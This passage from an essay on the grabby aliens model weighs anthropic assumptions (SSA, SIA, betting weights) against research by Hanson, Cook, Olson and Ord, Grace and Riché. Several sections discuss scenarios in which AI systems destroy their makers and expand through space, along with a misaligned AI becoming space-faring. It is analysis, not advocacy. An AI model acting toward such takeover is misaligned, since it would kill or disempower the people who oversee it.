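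Ho and Monton (2004) replied in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation* that an improbable position doesn't refute a theory. Hardly anyone has a home of exactly 917.354628 square feet, but a woman who measures hers and gets that number hasn't found a problem with anthropic reasoning. An improbable observation counts against a theory only if some rival theory makes it more probable, and then the rival's prior plausibility matters too. This is a good point, but it doesn't help the grabby aliens argument in particular. The theory that grabby aliens exist is such a rival, because it makes our early date more probable, but so is the theory that nobody expands, which makes it more probable that we find ourselves in a small civilization.

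Hanson has answered such objections by saying that we are bound to be unusual in some ways and no theory can explain all of them. He recommends looking for a view that makes each oddity less odd, though we may not find one. This answer is inadequate if the aliens are conscious and numerous, because the hypothesis then removes one oddity by creating a larger one.

One way out is to suppose that the expanders aren't observers. Barta calls this "zombification" and suggests that they might be unconscious AI systems, or organisms that evolved beyond the need for consciousness. In the LessWrong post *Re Hanson’s Grabby Aliens*, Lorec proposes that most civilizations accidentally create an AI optimizer with its own goals early in their history. The optimizer then eliminates sentience and hoards the available energy for the rest of the universe's lifetime, so most sentient beings who live in a civilization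 live in a young one. Lorec isn't defending Hanson, and thinks that one civilization per visible universe is an ordinary number. Some commenters rejected the question that both Lorec and Hanson are trying to answer. One argued that you are your parents' child, so you could never have been born in the far future, whoever else lives there.

If no grabby alien is conscious, SSA over all observers again favours World B by 50 to 1. But this result requires almost every grabby civilization to lack consciousness. Suppose each grabby civilization holds the equivalent of 10,000 Milky Ways, and there are 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. On Olum's population figures, if just one grabby civilization in a billion were conscious, the conscious grabby civilizations would have as many people as all the quiet ones combined. It also wouldn't be enough for grabby aliens to lose consciousness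 gradually as they expanded, because the early stages of expansion would already produce far more observers than a single planet.

The escape also lowers the prior probability of World B, because it requires every grabby alien to be unconscious. If you give that a 1% chance, supposing that grabby aliens exist, the 50 to 1 odds in favour of World B become 2 to 1 in favour of World A. The reduction is much smaller for someone who already expects AI to replace conscious life almost everywhere.

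### Does the conclusion follow if we grant SSA?

Even if we accept the paper's reference class and leave out grabby observers, our date could have other explanations, such as few hard steps or planets that don't stay habitable for long. Cook compared them in a single Bayesian model with eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, the maximum habitable lifetime and the transition chance. He then updated on the fact that we arrived about 4.5 billion years into a habitable window of about 5.5 billion years, and that we see no grabby civilizations.

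With his middle prior, he ended up 85% confident that we are alone in the observable universe. A prior that favoured fewer hard steps gave 64%, and one that favoured more gave 92%. The model implies that planets don't stay habitable much longer than Earth. This mostly explains our date, so a deadline adds little to the explanation.

Counting grabby observers raised the middle figure only to 89%. The effect is much smaller than in the toy example, where World A has no grabby observers. Cook models a universe so large that it has grabby civilizations somewhere under every hypothesis, so counting their members penalizes every hypothesis.

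Cook also argues that the paper changes its reference class partway through. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the time that Earth has left, which in effect compares us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. But they judge whether we are early by comparing us with civilizations on planets of every lifetime. We wouldn't be especially early among civilizations on planets like Earth, because star formation will end and all those civilizations will appear within about 50 billion years. If we used planets of every lifetime throughout, finding ourselves on a short-lived one would be strong evidence for few hard steps.

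A simple case shows how strong. If every planet lasts 5 billion years, the likelihood of a civilization appearing at age 4.5 billion is proportional to n × 4.5^(n−1) / 5^n, where n is the number of hard steps. This is highest at nine or ten steps. Now add an equal number of planets that last 100 billion years. The likelihood becomes

n × 4.5^(n−1) / (5^n + 100^n),

and one hard step fits about 11 times better than two and nearly 160 times better than three. With more steps, almost every civilization would appear on a long-lived planet, much later in that planet's life.

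In a blog post, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that this calculation only repeats the paper's point that without a deadline, you have to accept either few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes. He also thinks Cook's priors largely determine Cook's results. Those priors have medians of 0, 1 and 3 for the number of hard steps and about 10 billion years for the maximum habitable lifetime, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. Cook also tried a wider prior with a median of 500 billion years, but updating on the evidence still lowered the median to 7 billion. Hanson attributes this to the 60% of the resulting probability that falls on cases with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is far too few to create a deadline.

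Hanson distinguishes two reasons why our short-lived planet is evidence for short maximum lifetimes. First, a higher maximum means there are more long-lived planets that we could have been on instead. Second, under the power law with just two hard steps, a planet that lasts 4,000 times longer is 16 million times more likely to produce a civilization. He argues that a deadline cancels this second, much larger effect.

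Hanson is right that a deadline and a short habitable lifetime are alternative explanations, and that a prior strongly favouring one of them will tend to decide the outcome. But how long a planet exists doesn't tell us how long it stays habitable, so the 5,000-billion-year figure doesn't show that Cook's prior was unreasonable. The number of planets also has a larger effect than the "modest" one Hanson describes. By his own rule, it amounts to about 63 to 1 over the full range from 5 billion to 20,000 billion years. A deadline doesn't remove this effect, for the same reason that Kipping's cut-off couldn't explain why we orbit a yellow star.

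Cook replied that his prior on hard steps had been naive, because what we know about evolution gives other reasons to expect more of them. But he stood by his point about reference classes and argued that a deadline only partly cancels the power law. If planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion, long-lived planets have 15 billion years to complete their steps, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, each would be about 3^6, or 729, times more likely than Earth to produce a civilization. An earlier deadline would shrink this advantage, but if grabby civilizations appear too early or there are too many of them, they leave no room for us. In one of Cook's comparisons, a case with about 5,200 grabby civilizations by 20 billion years fit our situation 10,000 times worse than a nearby case in which the expected number was only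 0.4.

Cook's credence that we are alone would fall from 85% to about 30% if we were certain that some planets stay habitable for at least 20 billion years, and to about 10% if we were certain that some do for at least 50 billion. The 20-billion-year case doesn't require life around red dwarfs, because orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun, last 15 to 30 billion years. But planets would also have to stay geologically suitable for that long, which Kipping's preferred limit of 10 billion years would rule out.

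## What changes under other anthropic assumptions, and what follows for expansion by AI?

Under SIA, the case for grabby aliens doesn't depend on our being early. SIA favours worlds in which many civilizations, like ours, appear at our date in a region nobody has taken. Their number grows as human-level civilizations become more common, until so many expand that little empty space remains. SIA therefore points to a universe in which expansion is well under way but not finished.

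*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a formula for this. For a given transition chance and expansion speed, the number of civilizations in our position is proportional to X × e^(−X). Here X is again the average number of frontiers that would have reached a random point by now, and e^(−X) is the share of the universe still empty. The number peaks at X = 1, when 63% of the universe is full. It is 37 times smaller at X = 0.01, where almost nobody has expanded, and about 800 times smaller at X = 10, where almost no room remains.

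Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude for the rate of new civilizations as equally likely. Their formula then implies that the share of the universe already taken is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If we would have noticed every expanding civilization whose light has reached us, the average share falls to 42% for expansion at nine-tenths of the speed of light and 11% for expansion at half the speed of light. The result would be the same if we had appeared late, because the calculation doesn't depend on our date.

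In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook estimates that the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% under SIA for all three of his priors, compared with 85% under SSA for his middle prior. In one simulated world that fits our situation especially well, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it.

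SIA also makes it less puzzling that we appeared when we did. If some planets stay habitable for longer, the number of planets like Earth doesn't increase, but there may be more grabby civilizations to take our place before we appear. Cook finds that SIA therefore strongly favours short habitable lifetimes. Someone who accepts SIA can believe in grabby aliens and also think we aren't especially early.

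Many people distrust SIA because it settles factual questions too easily. Xu retells the standard example in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and a simple experiment could decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. Cook's figure of 0.1% rests on the same kind of reasoning.

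### Does SIA predict that we won't expand?

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to produce a civilization that expands and lasts. It could be behind us, for example at the origin of life, or ahead of us. Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA makes the filter likely to be ahead.

Hanson explains her argument in a blog post from the same year, *Very Bad News*. He imagines three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the third world, and its probability rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

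In the grabby aliens model, the transition chance is the chance that a quiet civilization gives rise to a grabby one. Olson and Ord show that the self-indication assumption (SIA) divides the prior probability of each transition chance by the chance itself. If you thought that 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 were equally likely, under SIA you should favour the lower figure by 1,000 to 1, because it allows many more civilizations to appear before expansion fills the universe.

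Olson and Ord find that SIA lowers the estimated chance of passing every independent obstacle that all civilizations face, including the chance of surviving long enough to choose whether to expand or stay home. Someone who thought the survival rate was equally likely to be 10% or 90% would lower their expected rate from 50% to 18%. Searching the sky doesn't change this result. Only a successful launch by humanity would restore the original estimate, and by then humanity would no longer need the lower estimate as a warning.

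Hanson accepted Grace's argument in 2010 and wrote that it "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk. He had already adopted the self-indication assumption (SIA) to block the ordinary doomsday argument. That position is in tension with the 2021 paper, since SIA gives no special support to a deadline just because it makes our date typical.

An early reader who had endorsed Grace's argument withdrew his support in *SIA won't doom you*. He objected that arguments about the filter depend on time and that we know roughly how old the universe is. Olson and Ord later included our date in their calculation and still reached Grace's conclusion, so the objection fails in their model.

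A larger problem is that the argument can favour a universe where nobody expands. Cook's prior excludes transition chances below 1%, which limits how far SIA can lower them. Suppose instead that we give real weight to the possibility that nobody ever expands, and that up to 10,000 human-level civilizations could appear per cubic billion light-years every billion years. By Olson and Ord's formula, SIA then favours a universe where nobody expands over one where everyone expands at half the speed of light by about 1.6 million to 1. So SIA supports grabby aliens only if we have other reasons to think that a reasonable fraction of civilizations expand.

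SIA has a similar effect on expansion speed. Olson and Ord find that it divides the prior probability of each speed by the cube of the speed, since slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who initially gave equal odds to a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light would become 99.9% confident in the slower speed. They propose this as a test of SIA, because if it is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send a spacecraft at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties.

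The fact that we see no expanding civilizations weakens that prediction, because slow ones would be visible long before they arrived. If astronomers could detect every expanding civilization whose light has reached us, finding none would restore the prior exactly. If they could detect only half, finding none would still reduce the odds in favour of the slower speed from 729:1 to less than 2:1. Olson and Ord don't estimate what fraction astronomers could detect with current telescopes.

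The choice of anthropic assumption affects the model's estimate that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light. Under SIA, seeing an empty sky only cancels the earlier shift towards slow expansion, leaving us no more confident in fast expansion than we were at the start.

### Counting simulated observers

Xu, whose post is based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replies that Grace's argument counts only civilizations that evolved naturally. An expanding civilization might also run computer simulations of people with observations like ours. Cook uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our galaxy's supercluster could support 10^29 simulated human lives per second. At that rate, a civilization could simulate as many humans as will have lived before expansion by using 10^−17 of those resources for one second.

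If expanding civilizations simulate their own past even occasionally, SIA favours worlds where expansion is common. In Cook's equations, if each grabby civilization runs a fixed number of these simulations, the number of observers like us is proportional to the number of civilizations in our position multiplied by the transition chance. That extra factor cancels Olson and Ord's division, so the transition chance goes back to its prior.

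Xu concludes that under SIA we are probably in a simulation, and that SIA provides little evidence about late filters in the world outside it. This isn't very reassuring, because whoever runs the simulation may turn it off. If we assume we aren't simulated, Grace's argument applies again.

The reply also requires simulated people to be conscious. Xu answers that there could be so many simulated people that SIA would favour the hypothesis even if we doubted this. Xu doesn't endorse SIA, but argues that anyone who uses it to predict doom can't consistently reject it when it predicts simulations. I think we should be less confident in both predictions, since each depends on letting a vast number of possible observers outweigh nearly everything else we know.

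### Betting weights instead of probabilities

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is a way to make choices without working out which world we are probably in. You keep your prior, assume that everyone in exactly your position will make the same choice as you, and calculate how much that shared choice would achieve in each world. This gives each possible world a betting weight, which is how much it should influence your decisions.

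Cook assumes that our choices have their most important effects through civilizations that later expand. For a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, he multiplies the prior probability of a world by the transition chance, the number of civilizations in our position, and the volume each of them would eventually hold. For an average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per individual, he also divides by the total volume that grabby civilizations hold, assuming that population is proportional to volume.

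| Weight on being alone in the observable universe | Prior with fewer hard steps | Middle prior | Prior with more hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (a probability) | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

Suppose civilizations in our position eventually hold 0.01% of space in a sparse universe, where all grabby civilizations together hold 0.1%. In a crowded universe of the same size, the figures are 10% and 100%. Our shared choice affects 1,000 times as much space in the crowded universe, so a total utilitarian gives that universe 1,000 times the weight. But the choice affects a tenth of the population in either universe, so an average utilitarian has no reason to favour the crowded one. Cook's figure for average utilitarians is close to his SSA result because both calculations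 divide by a total that grows as the universe becomes more crowded.

Cook notes that Lukas Finnveden had reached the same conclusions about SIA and total utilitarians in 2019. The two approaches still differ on the chance that a civilization becomes grabby. SIA gives more weight to worlds where few civilizations expand, but a total utilitarian's choices achieve little in those worlds, and the two effects cancel. In Cook's example of a world that should matter a great deal to a total utilitarian, about 90% of civilizations become grabby, compared with 2.5% in his SIA example. The total utilitarian example also has far fewer grabby civilizations, about 150 per observable universe, which leaves more space for each.

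Cook prefers betting weights to probabilities and finds total utilitarianism more appealing. He adds that the universe may be infinite, in which case adding up welfare no longer works, and some proposed fixes look more like average utilitarianism. The choice between 0.2% and 89% therefore depends on an unsettled ethical question as well as on astronomy.

### If the expanding party is an AI

Cook points out that an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and then expand, and he counts such an AI as a grabby civilization. He expects many civilizations to expand because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AI systems.

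AI takeover alone can't explain why we see no alien civilizations. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that if unfriendly AIs (UFAIs) regularly wiped out civilizations like ours, we should have seen one or been killed by one. An AI that kills its makers and expands is as visible as its makers would have been, and as likely to have reached us.

We can infer very little from the empty sky about whether AI will kill us. The empty sky limits how many civilizations expand, but not how many of the expanders are AIs that replaced their makers. If 10 civilizations in 1,000 expand, all 10 could be such AIs. If hardly any planets produce a civilization at our level, AI could destroy every civilization that does appear and the sky would still look empty. An AI could also kill its makers and then break down or stay at home. That would help explain why the sky is empty, but it could account for most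 of the missing civilizations only if such AIs almost never expanded.

Grace's argument does distinguish between these outcomes, because it raises the probability only of risks that prevent expansion. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she argues that SSA can also make future filters look larger, depending on the reference class. A commenter inferred that we should worry less about AI relative to other existential risks.

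Suppose that a civilization which expands is equally likely to be run by its makers or by an AI that killed them, and that you think a transition chance of 90% is as likely as one of 10%. Before applying SIA, you expect a 25% chance of an expanding AI takeover and a 50% chance of no expansion at all. After applying it, you expect 9% and 82%. The risk from an expanding AI falls only because something else is more likely to stop us first. If counting simulated observers restores your original estimate of the transition chance, or if you use a total utilitarian's betting weights, this reason for worrying less about AI disappears.

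### How much would our expansion matter?

The galaxies around us will stay unused unless we go there if no other civilization can reach them, but if others are on their way, our absence mostly changes who uses those galaxies. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) separates the question of whether other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that humanity's descendants would have used from the question of whether they would do about as much good with them. If the answer to both is yes, humanity's expansion matters much less from an impartial point of view.

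In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later post in the series, Riché estimates that others would take at least 84% of those resources. How much this reduces the value of our expansion depends on what the others do:

| Value of other civilizations' use of space, compared with ours | Value added by our expansion, compared with an otherwise empty universe |
|---|---|
| Equally good | 16% |
| Half as good | 58% |
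| Worthless | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good | 184% |

The discount applies to preventing extinction, but not to preventing takeover by a misaligned AI that expands, because that AI would take space from the other civilizations too. If the others would use space as well as we would, extinction that leaves nothing behind loses 16% of the value of the space we could have used. An expanding AI whose use of space is worthless loses all of that value, about six times as much. These figures leave out the deaths of everyone on Earth, which are the same in both cases.

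Whether the others would use space well depends partly on which values we apply. In an exchange on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*, a reader asked whether alignment would then have to mean something other than alignment with human values. The reply was that the argument is meant for people with impartial values, who don't value something only because humans do. Someone who cares specifically about humanity's survival has no reason to accept the discount.

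The choice of decision theory is also disputed. In a forum comment, Riché says that the 84% discount applies under evidential decision theory, which counts what your choice indicates about similar agents elsewhere, but not under causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice brings about. How we make decisions affects the weight we give to crowded universes, and Cook's results show that the difference can be large. A total utilitarian using his approach should act as if others will probably claim much of the space we leave, while an average utilitarian should mostly act as if it will stay empty.

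### Conflict, trade and what an AI locks in

Meeting other civilizations could also change the value of the space we control. In Cook's simple model of conflict, all the grabby civilizations in our future light cone (the region we could ever affect) fight over it. Each civilization's chance of winning is proportional to its volume. The winner gets only the volume it could have reached on its own and the others lose everything, so conflict wastes resources on average.

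Cook finds that if conflict is likely enough, even a total utilitarian should act as if there are no other grabby civilizations in our future. His example for total utilitarians gives reason to doubt this. In peace, our descendants would hold 31% of the light cone, and if they were alone they could reach about 63%. If other civilizations hold the rest of the light cone, a war gives our descendants a 31% chance of getting 63%, or about 20% on average. Losing a third of the expected volume is far too little to overturn weights of about 500 to 1. The result may come from Cook's formula for the chance of winning, which divides our volume by the average share of the universe that grabby civilizations fill. When they are very rare, this "chance" exceeds one, which gives empty universes too much weight.

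Trade has the opposite effect. Cook supposes that an average utilitarian civilization can trade with others to improve the lives of the beings those others control. In one version, trades with 37% of the volume that grabby civilizations hold would do more good than using the same resources at home, and trades with 14% would do more than twice as much good. If such trades are common and profitable enough, even an average utilitarian should act as if there are many grabby civilizations, because our descendants could then influence more than their own territory.

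In Cook's example for SIA, light from a grabby civilization has about a one in 20 million chance of reaching us in the next hundred years. There is little hurry to expand. He calculates that waiting a century before expanding at half the speed of light would reduce the volume we could reach by about 0.000002%.

Cook thinks the subject matters now because humanity may hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence, on purpose or by accident. The AI's values, decision theory and commitments could then become permanent long before it meets another civilization. He expects AI systems to run the other grabby civilizations too, so designing ours carefully could reduce the chance of a destructive conflict with them. The case for acting now depends on early choices being permanent. If our descendants or the AI can revise them later, they will have hundreds of millions of years to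 prepare and will know far more than we do about the civilizations they will meet.
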